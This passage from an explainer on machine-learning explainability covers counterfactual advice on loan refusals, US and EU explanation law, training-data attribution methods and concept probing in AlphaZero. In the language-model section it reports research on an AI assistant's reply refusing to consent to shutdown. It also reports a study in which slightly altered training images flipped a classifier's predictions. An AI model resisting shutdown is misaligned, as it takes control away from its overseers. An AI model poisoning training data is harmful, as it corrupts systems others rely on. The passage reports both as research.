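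diversity = det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / [1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)]

For two identical suggestions, every entry of the matrix is 1 and the determinant is 0. With MADs of $15,000 and 50 points, the suggestions "$25,000 more" and "100 points more" are about 3.67 apart, which gives a diversity of about 0.95. The user must still decide how much closeness to give up for diversity.

Features can also affect each other. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual by changing some variables while holding the others constant, and their method requires no knowledge of cause and effect. But suppose our applicant uses a higher income to pay off debts, and each extra $1,000 raises their credit score by one point. An extra $20,000 would then be enough, because it adds 0.8 to the result directly and 0.2 through the credit score. If the applicant instead borrows money to train for a better job and loses 20 credit points,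 they need an extra $30,000. The original advice of $25,000 is wrong in both cases, even though it describes the model correctly. To correct it, the lender would need a causal model of the applicant's finances, which is much harder to obtain than the scoring model.

### When the lender retrains the model

Advice about the future can also fail because the model changes. Wachter and colleagues were careful to describe recourse as based on "the current decision-making model", but raising an income or a credit score can take years. Suppose the lender retrains its model in the meantime and the new rule is

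0.03 × income + 0.012 × credit score − 9.9 ≥ 0

The original application would score −1.02, almost the same as before. Both pieces of advice were correct when the lender gave them, but an applicant who followed the advice to earn $65,000 now scores −0.27 and is refused again. One who instead raised their credit score to 740 scores 0.18 and gets the loan.

The nearest counterfactual is especially fragile because it lies on the boundary between refusal and approval. The advice fails if retraining the model lowers the score at that point even slightly. If retraining is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, about half of such advice will fail.

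Advice can include a safety margin. If the lender had told the applicant to aim for a score of 0.4 instead of 0, the target income would have been $75,000, which is just enough under the new rule. ROAR, which Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju proposed in 2021, adds a margin systematically by looking for changes that would succeed even under the least favourable model within a set distance of the current one. They tested it against models retrained on corrected data, newer data and data from other places, and its advice remained valid more often than that of standard methods. However, applicants may have to make larger changes than the current model requires.

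Retraining can also change the apparent reason for a refusal, as in Caraker and colleagues' credit example. They compared attributions rather than advice, but their result suggests that models trained on the same data could lead to different advice for similar applicants. A lender could avoid the problem by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it might then lend to people who are too risky according to its newer model.

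### The American duty to give specific reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons. Under the official commentary, these must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can therefore give "income" as a reason without saying how much would have been enough.

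On 26 May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, confirmed that this duty applies "even if the creditor is relying on credit models using complex algorithms". Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) set out that position for the officials who enforce the law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained that a lender can't excuse itself by saying that it doesn't know how its model reached a decision, or simply tell applicants that they failed to meet its proprietary standards. Another firm, Cooley, concluded in *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) that using a model may break the law if it is too complex for the lender to state the reason for a refusal.

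The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 along with 66 other documents, though the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) noted that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary of the withdrawal notice, the agency had changed its policy to generally not issuing guidance documents, and didn't dispute the content of the ones it withdrew. The duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, but lenders no longer have an official statement of how it applies to black-box models, and applicants can no longer cite one.

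### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that Article 15(1)(h) does provide "a genuine right to an explanation".

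The case, C-203/22, concerned a woman the court calls CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had calculated her score, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

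An expert appointed by the Viennese court recommended that she receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same rule produced over the surrounding year, so that she could verify the explanation.

The EU court, by contrast, said that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a description of every step wouldn't be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't use either. A model's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria couldn't keep a rule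 that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

The ruling also describes something close to a counterfactual. The court said that the Austrian judges could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data "would have led to a different result". The court allowed this for one kind of case and didn't say that every counterfactual is adequate. It also required that the person be able to understand which of their data the system had used, which a single counterfactual doesn't show.

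Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a separate right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of "the main elements of the decision taken" (European Commission, *Article 86*). It applies to decisions that a company or public body bases on output from certain high-risk systems, a category that includes credit scoring (Gibson Dunn, 2026). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

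Article 86 applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left unchanged. But that regulation postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules for classifying systems such as credit scoring as high-risk, along with most of the obligations attached to them. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it is unclear whether an applicant can rely on it before then. Under the regulation, the Act will also apply to high-risk systems already in use by that date only if their design later changes significantly. On that wording, a private lender could keep an old scoring model outside Article 86 indefinitely.

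The new right may add little for loan applicants anyway. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, concludes that it gives way when the GDPR right applies. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc also predicts that its practical effect will be limited. It could matter most when an employee makes the final decision using a model's output, because the GDPR right discussed in CK's case covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August that the European Parliament was still considering a separate proposal to amend the GDPR.

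### Does a counterfactual give the real reason?

The European phrase "actually applied" and the American "actually considered or scored" both require something close to faithfulness. CK's case shows why, since "equal weighting" sounds like an explanation but couldn't account for the result she received.

One advantage of a counterfactual is that anyone with access to the model can check it by submitting the changed application, whereas a SHAP score can't be confirmed with one query. But a correct counterfactual can still leave out the reason that matters most. Suppose the lender's original rule also deducts 0.5 from applicants in certain postcodes. Someone with an income of $40,000 and a credit score of 740 would score 0 elsewhere and get the loan, but would score −0.5 in one of those postcodes and be refused. The lender could truthfully say that $12,500 more income or 50 more credit points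 would have led to approval. The applicant would not learn from either statement that the lender would have approved the same application from a postcode without the deduction.

A lender that offers only changes the applicant can make will systematically hide reasons such as postcode, which people can't easily change, and race, which they can't change at all. This restriction makes counterfactuals more useful as advice but less useful as grounds for a complaint. BEUC wants explanations to help consumers recognise discrimination and other violations of their rights, so lenders would also have to report features that applicants can't change.

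Feature attributions cover every feature, so they would give the postcode a score unless the comparison group had the same deduction. Their weakness is that the main reason can depend on the comparison. For the first applicant, with $40,000 and 640 points, here are the contributions to the shortfall against two possible reference applicants:

| Reference applicant | Shortfall due to income | Shortfall due to credit score |
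|---|---|---|
| $60,000 and 700 points | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| $45,000 and 690 points | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Income is the main reason in the first row and the credit score in the second. Both rows give correct SHAP scores for this simple model, so a lender asked for the "principal" reason could choose its answer by choosing the reference. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that attributions are also unreliable as advice in complex models.

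Neither method alone therefore guarantees the reasons the law requires. A better notice would list all the data used, give the largest contributions along with the reference group, and offer several counterfactuals, at least one of which varies features the applicant can't change. Even then, applicants would have to trust the lender's account, because they can't run the model themselves. A regulator or court could require the lender to run the altered applications and show the results, which would test the counterfactuals without making the formula public.

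## Dogs, fish and mislabelled emails: tracing a prediction to its training examples

Unlike counterfactual explanations, which change the input, training-data attribution changes the data the model learned from. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked how a prediction would change if one training example had been left out. Calculating this directly requires retraining the model once for every example, so they estimated it with influence functions, which statisticians had used since the 1970s to find data points with an unusual effect on a fitted model.

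They measure change by the loss, the number that training minimises, which is larger the further an output is from its label. A training example is helpful to a prediction if leaving it out would raise the loss on that prediction, and harmful if leaving it out would lower that loss.

### Two classifiers and one fish

Koh and Liang trained two classifiers on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. One was Inception v3, a deep network already trained on general photographs, and they retrained only its top layer. The other was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, set up to compare images by how closely their pixels matched. They then picked a fish photograph that both classifiers got right and estimated how much each training image had influenced the two predictions.

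For the support vector machine, a training image's influence depended on its pixel distance from the test photograph. Distant images had almost no effect, nearby fish mostly helped the prediction, and nearby dogs mostly harmed it. Pixel distance mattered much less for the deep network. Its two most helpful images shared the distinctive markings of a clownfish, and some of its other helpful images were dogs, which presumably helped the network distinguish fish from dogs.

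The two models therefore reached the same correct answer in different ways, which their accuracy alone would not reveal. But the comparison used only one photograph, and nobody knew in advance which training images should be influential, so it illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

### Finding wrong labels and missing patients

The search for mislabelled emails did have a known answer. Koh and Liang took 4,147 emails from a standard spam collection and reversed the labels of a random 10%. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a weight for each word and converts the total into a probability. They simulated a person checking the emails one at a time and correcting any wrong label.

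The repair took fewer checks when the simulated person started with the emails that most influenced the model's loss on those same emails than when they started with the highest-loss emails or went in random order. This result held over 40 repetitions with different labels reversed. Random reversals are probably easier to find than real mistakes, which tend to involve borderline cases such as newsletters.

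In another test, the researchers skewed the training data for a model that predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the roughly 20,000 patients were children under ten, and three of those had returned. The researchers removed 20 children who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned. The model trained on this data misclassified many children in the test set. Reading its weights didn't reveal the problem, because 14 of its 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. Influence scores revealed it, because the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential on a misclassified child's prediction as the next most influential patient. Both tests used simple models. Later experiments with bone-age X-rays tested training-example rankings on deep networks with planted shortcuts.

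Influence scores can also help an attacker. For each of 591 test images, Koh and Liang tried to reverse the dog-and-fish network's prediction by altering a single training image too slightly for anyone to see and retraining the top layer. They succeeded for 335 of them. When they altered ten training images per test image, they succeeded for all but one.

### The formula

Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples. If training example z is removed, the loss on a test input changes by approximately

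(1/n) × ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and measures how strongly z pulls on each parameter. Examples that the model fits badly pull harder, which is why wrong labels stand out.
- H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how steeply the loss on the whole training set rises when the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives a large shift in directions where the data offer little resistance and a small one elsewhere.
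- ∇L(z_test) converts the shift in parameters into a change in the test loss.
- 1/n is the weight of one example in the average.

A positive result means z was helpful. In a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, leaving the Hessian, H, out of the formula made every training 7 look helpful to a test 7. With H included, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

The formula treats the removal of z as a gradual fall in its weight from 1/n to zero. It uses the rate at which the parameters first change and treats that rate as constant. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang never compute it in full. They approximate H⁻¹∇L(z_test) once with an iterative procedure, then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example.

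### A worked example with three numbers

Suppose the model is a single number θ, the training data are 1, 2 and 9, and the loss is (θ − z)². The best fit is the mean, 4. For the example 9, the gradient is 2 × (4 − 9) = −10, and the Hessian is 2. Removing the 9 should therefore shift θ by about

(1/3) × (−10) / 2 = −1.67

which takes it to 2.33. Refitting to 1 and 2 gives 1.5, so the formula captures only two-thirds of the real shift of −2.5.

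The formula underestimates the shift because H still includes the 9's contribution. In this model, the true shift is (4 − 9)/(n − 1), while the formula gives (4 − 9)/n. With 1,000 examples, the formula would capture 99.9% of the effect of removing one, but only half of the effect of removing half of the data.

The estimated loss can be further off than the estimated parameter. For a test value of 3, the loss starts at 1, and the formula predicts that removing the 9 will lower it by 3.33, to −2.33, which is impossible for a squared error. The true loss rises to 2.25, because θ moves past 3 and ends up further away on the other side.

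### What the formula estimates in a deep network

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of actual retraining. The two matched closely for a logistic regression on handwritten digits. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86, but they compared only the 100 most influential examples and continued training the finished network instead of starting from scratch.

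The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Deep networks usually meet neither condition. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between the estimate and retraining into five parts:

1. Starting point: a network that trains from scratch can settle on a different solution from one that continues from existing parameters, and the formula describes only the area around the existing ones.
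2. Damping: the Hessian of a deep network often has no usable inverse, so researchers add a constant λ to its diagonal. This has the same effect as penalising any movement away from the current parameters.
3. Unfinished training: developers usually stop before the loss reaches its minimum. Further training without z then also improves the fit to all the other examples, which has nothing to do with z.
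4. Straight-line error: the parameters don't keep moving at their initial rate.
5. Solver error: the iterative procedure only approximates H⁻¹.

In the neural networks they tested, the first three accounted for most of the gap. Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula gives a good answer to a different question. Starting from the trained parameters θˢ, it estimates the parameters that minimise

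(1/n) Σ D(new output, old output) − (1/n) L(z) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

D measures how far the output for each training example has moved. The model thus gets worse on z while keeping its other outputs and its parameters close to what they were. The researchers named this the proximal Bregman response function. They deleted 20 random digits from the training data, one at a time, and correlated the influence estimates with three measured effects on the test loss:

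| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training of the finished network | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The figures in the first two columns are imprecise because they come from only 20 deletions, but the contrast with the last column is clear. The formula can still help find wrong labels, since that only requires knowing which examples conflict with the rest, but it can't reliably show whether a model would have answered differently without a particular person's data. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, still reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

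### Datamodels: 300,000 networks for one dataset

Retraining without one example is itself a noisy test, because the random seed also changes the output. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, dealt with this by removing half of the data at a time and averaging over a huge number of networks. Their method resembles LIME, with training examples in place of words or image patches and the entire training process in place of the black box:

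1. Choose a random half of the training set and train a network on it.
2. Record the network's output for the test image. Ilyas and colleagues used the margin, which is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class.
3. Repeat many times, then fit a linear model that predicts the margin from which examples were included:

g(S′) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ × (1 if example i is in S′, otherwise 0)

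The weight θᵢ estimates how much including example i adds to the margin. As in LIME, the fit uses the lasso.

For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, the researchers trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the set. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics card, so a machine with eight cards could train 40,000 a day. The researchers used the same networks for every test image. On new random halves, the linear predictions correlated above 0.99 with the true margins, averaged over 100 networks per half. Pooling all the test images makes a high correlation easier to reach, because some images are easier than others whatever the training data, but the relationship also held for individual images.

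The linear models were fitted using only random halves of the training set, so predicting the effect of removing chosen examples is a harder test. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 selected images and retrained. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.96.

They also used the weights to find how few training images a prediction depends on. About half of 300 random test images could be misclassified if 250 or fewer chosen training images (0.5% of the data) were removed, and a fifth if fewer than 40 were removed. Retraining confirmed the misclassification in over 90% of cases. So a prediction may depend on a small group of examples even if removing any one of them would not change it, and a leave-one-out test can miss this. The largest weights also revealed near-copies of test images in the training set, which is a flaw in the benchmark.

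### How TRAK cut the cost

Few developers can train a model 300,000 times. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, needed only a handful of networks. They replaced each network with a logistic regression, for which statisticians already had an accurate leave-one-out formula:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters for every training example. Close to the trained parameters, the output changes almost linearly, so these gradients can serve as the features of a logistic regression.
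2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it from millions of numbers to a manageable list. With high probability, this approximately preserves the inner products between gradients, which are what the next step needs.
3. Score the training examples with a simplified version of the leave-one-out formula:

τ(z) = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

4. Average the parts of this formula over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data.
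5. Shrink all the scores towards zero and drop the smallest.

Here φ(z) is the shortened gradient for the input being explained, and Φ stacks the training examples' shortened gradients. The term (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ takes the place of H⁻¹. Q contains one minus the probability the network gives to each training example's correct class, so examples it has learned confidently receive little weight.

Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score to compare methods. For each of many random subsets of the training data, they add up the scores a method gives to the examples in the subset. They then measure how well these totals rank the outputs of networks trained on those subsets. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. On CIFAR-10 and a question-answering dataset, TRAK could match datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computing time, and it clearly beat influence functions.

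### Language models with billions of parameters

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied the influence formula to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, where the previous record was 300 million. It treated each layer separately and approximated that layer's part of the Hessian with a technique called EK-FAC. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, EK-FAC replaces a trillion Hessian entries with two matrices of about a million entries each and a list of a million correction factors.

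In one case, Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages had only words in common with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, they included a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal doesn't want its crew to leave, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The researchers took this as a sign that such replies imitate the training text and don't come from sophisticated planning.

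That reading goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The reply came from an assistant that had received further training, but the influence scores covered only the original training on general text, and only some of the layers and a fraction of the text. The researchers also checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response, not against retraining. They found that a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order, which is hard to explain if influence depends on meaning.

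In 2025 a method came much closer to real retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, did without the Hessian. Their method goes backwards through the entire training run, step by step, and adds up how each example's weight affected the final output. They also fixed the random seed and the order of the data, so that the method predicts what this particular run would have produced with different data. They removed a random 1% of the examples many times, retrained, and computed the linear datamodeling score:

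| Model | MAGIC | Earlier methods (TRAK and EK-FAC) |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | About 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B, a language model, during further training on instructions | 0.97 | No better than chance |

These results suggest that Koh and Liang's straight line was a reasonable approximation for small changes, and that earlier methods had got its slope wrong. MAGIC's score fell when the researchers removed 20% of the data, as we would expect from the three-number example.

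Explaining one prediction with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. TRAK and EK-FAC need more computation for the first prediction but very little for each additional one. MAGIC also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, so the procedure may need to be modified. The language-model tests involved only further training on modest datasets. Repeating the original training of a large model several times to explain one sentence would take too much computation to be practical.

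The influence formula gives the same value if the training example and the test input swap places, so the calculation can be run in reverse, which takes less computation. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that does this. It trains the model slightly towards a generated text and slightly away from it, then ranks the training examples by how much the loss on each one changes.

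### Checking the rankings by removing the evidence

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two main ways to validate these methods: retraining on random subsets of the data, as in the linear datamodeling score, and checking whether a method ranks known supporting examples first. Retraining is the more direct test. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates for large language models can be a weak match for the effects of actually changing the data.

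Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, combined the two approaches. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), then trained them again without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences must have made the difference. Then they checked how many of the ten top-ranked training sentences came from the removed set. The best results for the largest models were:

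| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten from the removed sentences |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, from a general collection of texts | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |

An ordinary keyword search found the "himself" sentences every time and matched the best influence method on word order, though it did worse on the rest. The influence methods also had help that users rarely have, because the researchers ranked sentences by their influence on the correct answer minus their influence on a wrong one. For two of the four grammatical patterns, influence on the correct answer alone wasn't enough.

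Many of the apparent misses were relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts from Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top ten examples mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. Removing every sentence the researchers could find that mentioned both, along with many that mentioned only one, reduced accuracy on these facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. A model can apparently often pick the right answer without having seen the fact stated, which may partly explain why so many of the top examples mentioned only one of the two. In such cases, no single sentence is the source of the answer.

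The experiments used one random seed and searched a sample of five million sentences. Repeating them would take about 730 hours of GPU time. The models were tiny by 2026 standards. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Errors of this size matter if the rankings are used to decide who gets paid. Sindlinger and colleagues list compensating the owners of training data as a possible use, and warn that a wrong attribution could lead to unfair payments or misplaced blame. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports their claim. Both a company that wants to deny using an author's work and an author who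 wants to be paid for it could do this.

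## Chess knowledge in AlphaZero: looking for human concepts inside a network

Concept-based explanation methods search a network's internal activations for ideas that people already use, such as "king safety" in chess. Unlike LIME and the general form of SHAP, they need access to those activations.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, is a demanding test for methods that look for human concepts in a network. It learned entirely by playing against itself, so any such concepts in its network can't have been copied from human games.

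### Finding the direction of a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. It can estimate whether stripes matter to a prediction of "zebra", even though the network's inputs are pixels and none of them stands for stripes:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. They needn't come from the training data.
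2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.
4. For each photograph x of a zebra, calculate how fast the "zebra" output would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

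S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

5. Calculate the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. This is the TCAV score.

Here f(x) is the layer's activations, and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into the output for "zebra". Suppose the layer has two units and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one photograph is (3, −1), S is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, which is positive. If the gradient for another is (1, −1), S is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which is negative. The score describes a whole class, so TCAV gives a global explanation. The score depends only on the sign of S, not its size, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every zebra photograph would get the maximum score of 1.

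Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs. They discard the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this check removed a spurious result in which dots seemed important to "zebra".

Their medical example was a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade also scored fairly high, which fitted the network's known tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor advising the researchers said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less importance for grade 1.

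Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to measure how much it relied on the image. TCAV scores closely matched this measure. When 50 crowd workers used heat maps to judge whether the image or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Other researchers later tested TCAV on a harder case, bone-age X-rays with planted shortcuts.

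### Reading chess concepts from activations

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) applied a similar idea to chess. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that plays out possible continuations. Given a position, the network estimates who will win and how promising each move is. The researchers studied only the network, which has 20 main layers, at many points during a million training steps.

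They didn't need to collect examples of each concept, because a chess concept can be a formula that takes a position and returns a number. "Has both bishops" returns 1 or 0, and "material" returns a score for the pieces each side has left. Many of the formulas came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine written by people, and the researchers wrote 116 more themselves. For each concept c, they trained a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the concept's value from the activations z in one layer. They chose the weights w to minimise

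Σ (w · z − c)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The second term pushes most weights to zero, as in LIME's lasso. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used logistic regression. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and scored it on 30,000 others. They trained a new probe for every layer and stage of AlphaZero's training, so they could map when and where each concept became readable.

*Probing Classifiers* (2021) gives the usual argument for simple probes, which is that a more complex probe might learn the concept itself. As controls, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board, on a network with random weights and on random labels. For many concepts, the probes did poorly on the raw board and the untrained network, so training must have made those concepts easier to read from the network.

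Many concepts stayed hard to detect until about training step 32,000. After that, accuracy rose quickly from layer to layer over the first ten or so layers, then levelled off. Some concepts later became harder to detect again. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its activations matched Stockfish's measure of threats less well, and after 100,000 steps material also became harder to predict from the later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a different chess network of grandmaster strength. Probes detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. Human concepts may therefore describe such a network's early processing much better than the processing closest to its choice of move.

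McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 where the estimate was too favourable to White, White was about to capture Black's queen in an exchange. The researchers suggest that the network had already accounted for the capture, which Stockfish handles in its search.

### Two routes to chess mastery

A second analysis measured how well human concepts could predict the network's estimate of who would win. When the only inputs were the differences in the number of each piece, the fitted piece values approached those in chess books after about 128,000 training steps. When the inputs were broader concepts, material and space mattered from about step 2,000, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only around step 32,000.

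Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, reached a similar conclusion from the games. Before seeing the other results, he compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version from step 16,000 had a crude grasp of material, the one from step 32,000 had a solid grasp, and later versions improved mainly in attack and king safety.

The history of opening moves was less similar. The researchers measured the variety of first moves in bits, where a higher number means a more even spread over more moves:

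| | Variety of first moves | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, start of training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero, after a million steps | 2.86 bits | About 7 |
| Recorded human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | About 1.3 |
| Top human games, late 20th century | 1.87 bits | About 3.7 |

AlphaZero started with every legal move and narrowed its choice. People did the opposite, starting with one favourite move and adding others. The comparison is uneven because the human records come mostly from fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's include its games as a beginner.

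AlphaZero's preferences also varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two of four runs gave one of these replies a probability of about 90%, and the remaining runs gave the second reply a probability nearly as high. As with Caraker and colleagues' credit models, an explanation of one trained network may not hold for another trained in the same way.

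### Information present and information used

The main objection to probing is that a network can contain information it doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads. Suppose a layer has two units, a and b, and the output is 2a. A probe can read b perfectly, yet changing b has no effect on the output.

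Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. In one type of network, a probe still identified tense 82.79% of the time, against 82.93% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary text. Much of this information came from the ready-made word representations the networks started with. When the researchers used random ones instead, accuracy in a comparable test fell from 82% to 61% (chance was 50%). Their probe was a small neural network, so the exact figures may not apply to linear probes.

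In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from a language model's activations and measured how the model's predictions changed. How accurately a probe could detect a property was not correlated with how much the predictions depended on it.

McGrath and colleagues' controls show that training made the concepts easier to read from the network, but not that AlphaZero uses them, and the researchers acknowledge that their method shows only correlation. AlphaZero may not use "imbalance", for example, which is Stockfish's score for the mix of pieces on each side. Probes could read it from early layers but not from the last main layer, and it contributed almost nothing to predicting AlphaZero's evaluation.

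TCAV partly answers the objection, because it measures how the output changes along the concept's direction. In the example with two units, the output has a slope of zero along b alone. But if a and b usually rise together in the concept's examples, the classifier might produce the direction (0.6, 0.8). The output's slope in that direction is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for every input, so b would get a perfect TCAV score even though the network ignores it. The result therefore depends on which examples the user collects.

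Another way to check whether a network uses a concept is to test its behaviour. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied a version of AlphaZero that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. The researchers trained probes to detect nine patterns that beginners learn, and subtracted the accuracy of probes trained on scrambled boards from the accuracy of these probes. They then built positions in which the program could win only by using a particular pattern. By the end of training, it could use all the patterns that help to connect pieces. But in 25% of the tests of another kind of pattern, it wasted moves on cells that could no longer affect the result. The researchers didn't test whether failing to recognise a pattern caused the failure to use it.

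The most direct test is to edit the activations. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. A probe could reconstruct the board from the network's activations, with an error rate as low as about 2% per square according to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026). When the researchers edited the activations until the probe's reconstruction had one piece altered, the network's predictions changed to fit the legal moves on the altered board. This is strong evidence that the network used its internal board.

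*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a similar chess experiment, in which directions found by probes were added to or subtracted from the model's activations. Editing doesn't always confirm what probes find. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), probes could decode the opponent's future moves even where swapping activations between positions gave no conclusive evidence that the network used them. An edit can also create activations that never occur in real games, so a negative or surprising result is hard to interpret.

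### Teaching grandmasters new ideas

Probing can find only concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero had and people didn't. They began with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In each one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with a worse line it had considered, and looked for the vector v with the smallest total weight ‖v‖₁ such that

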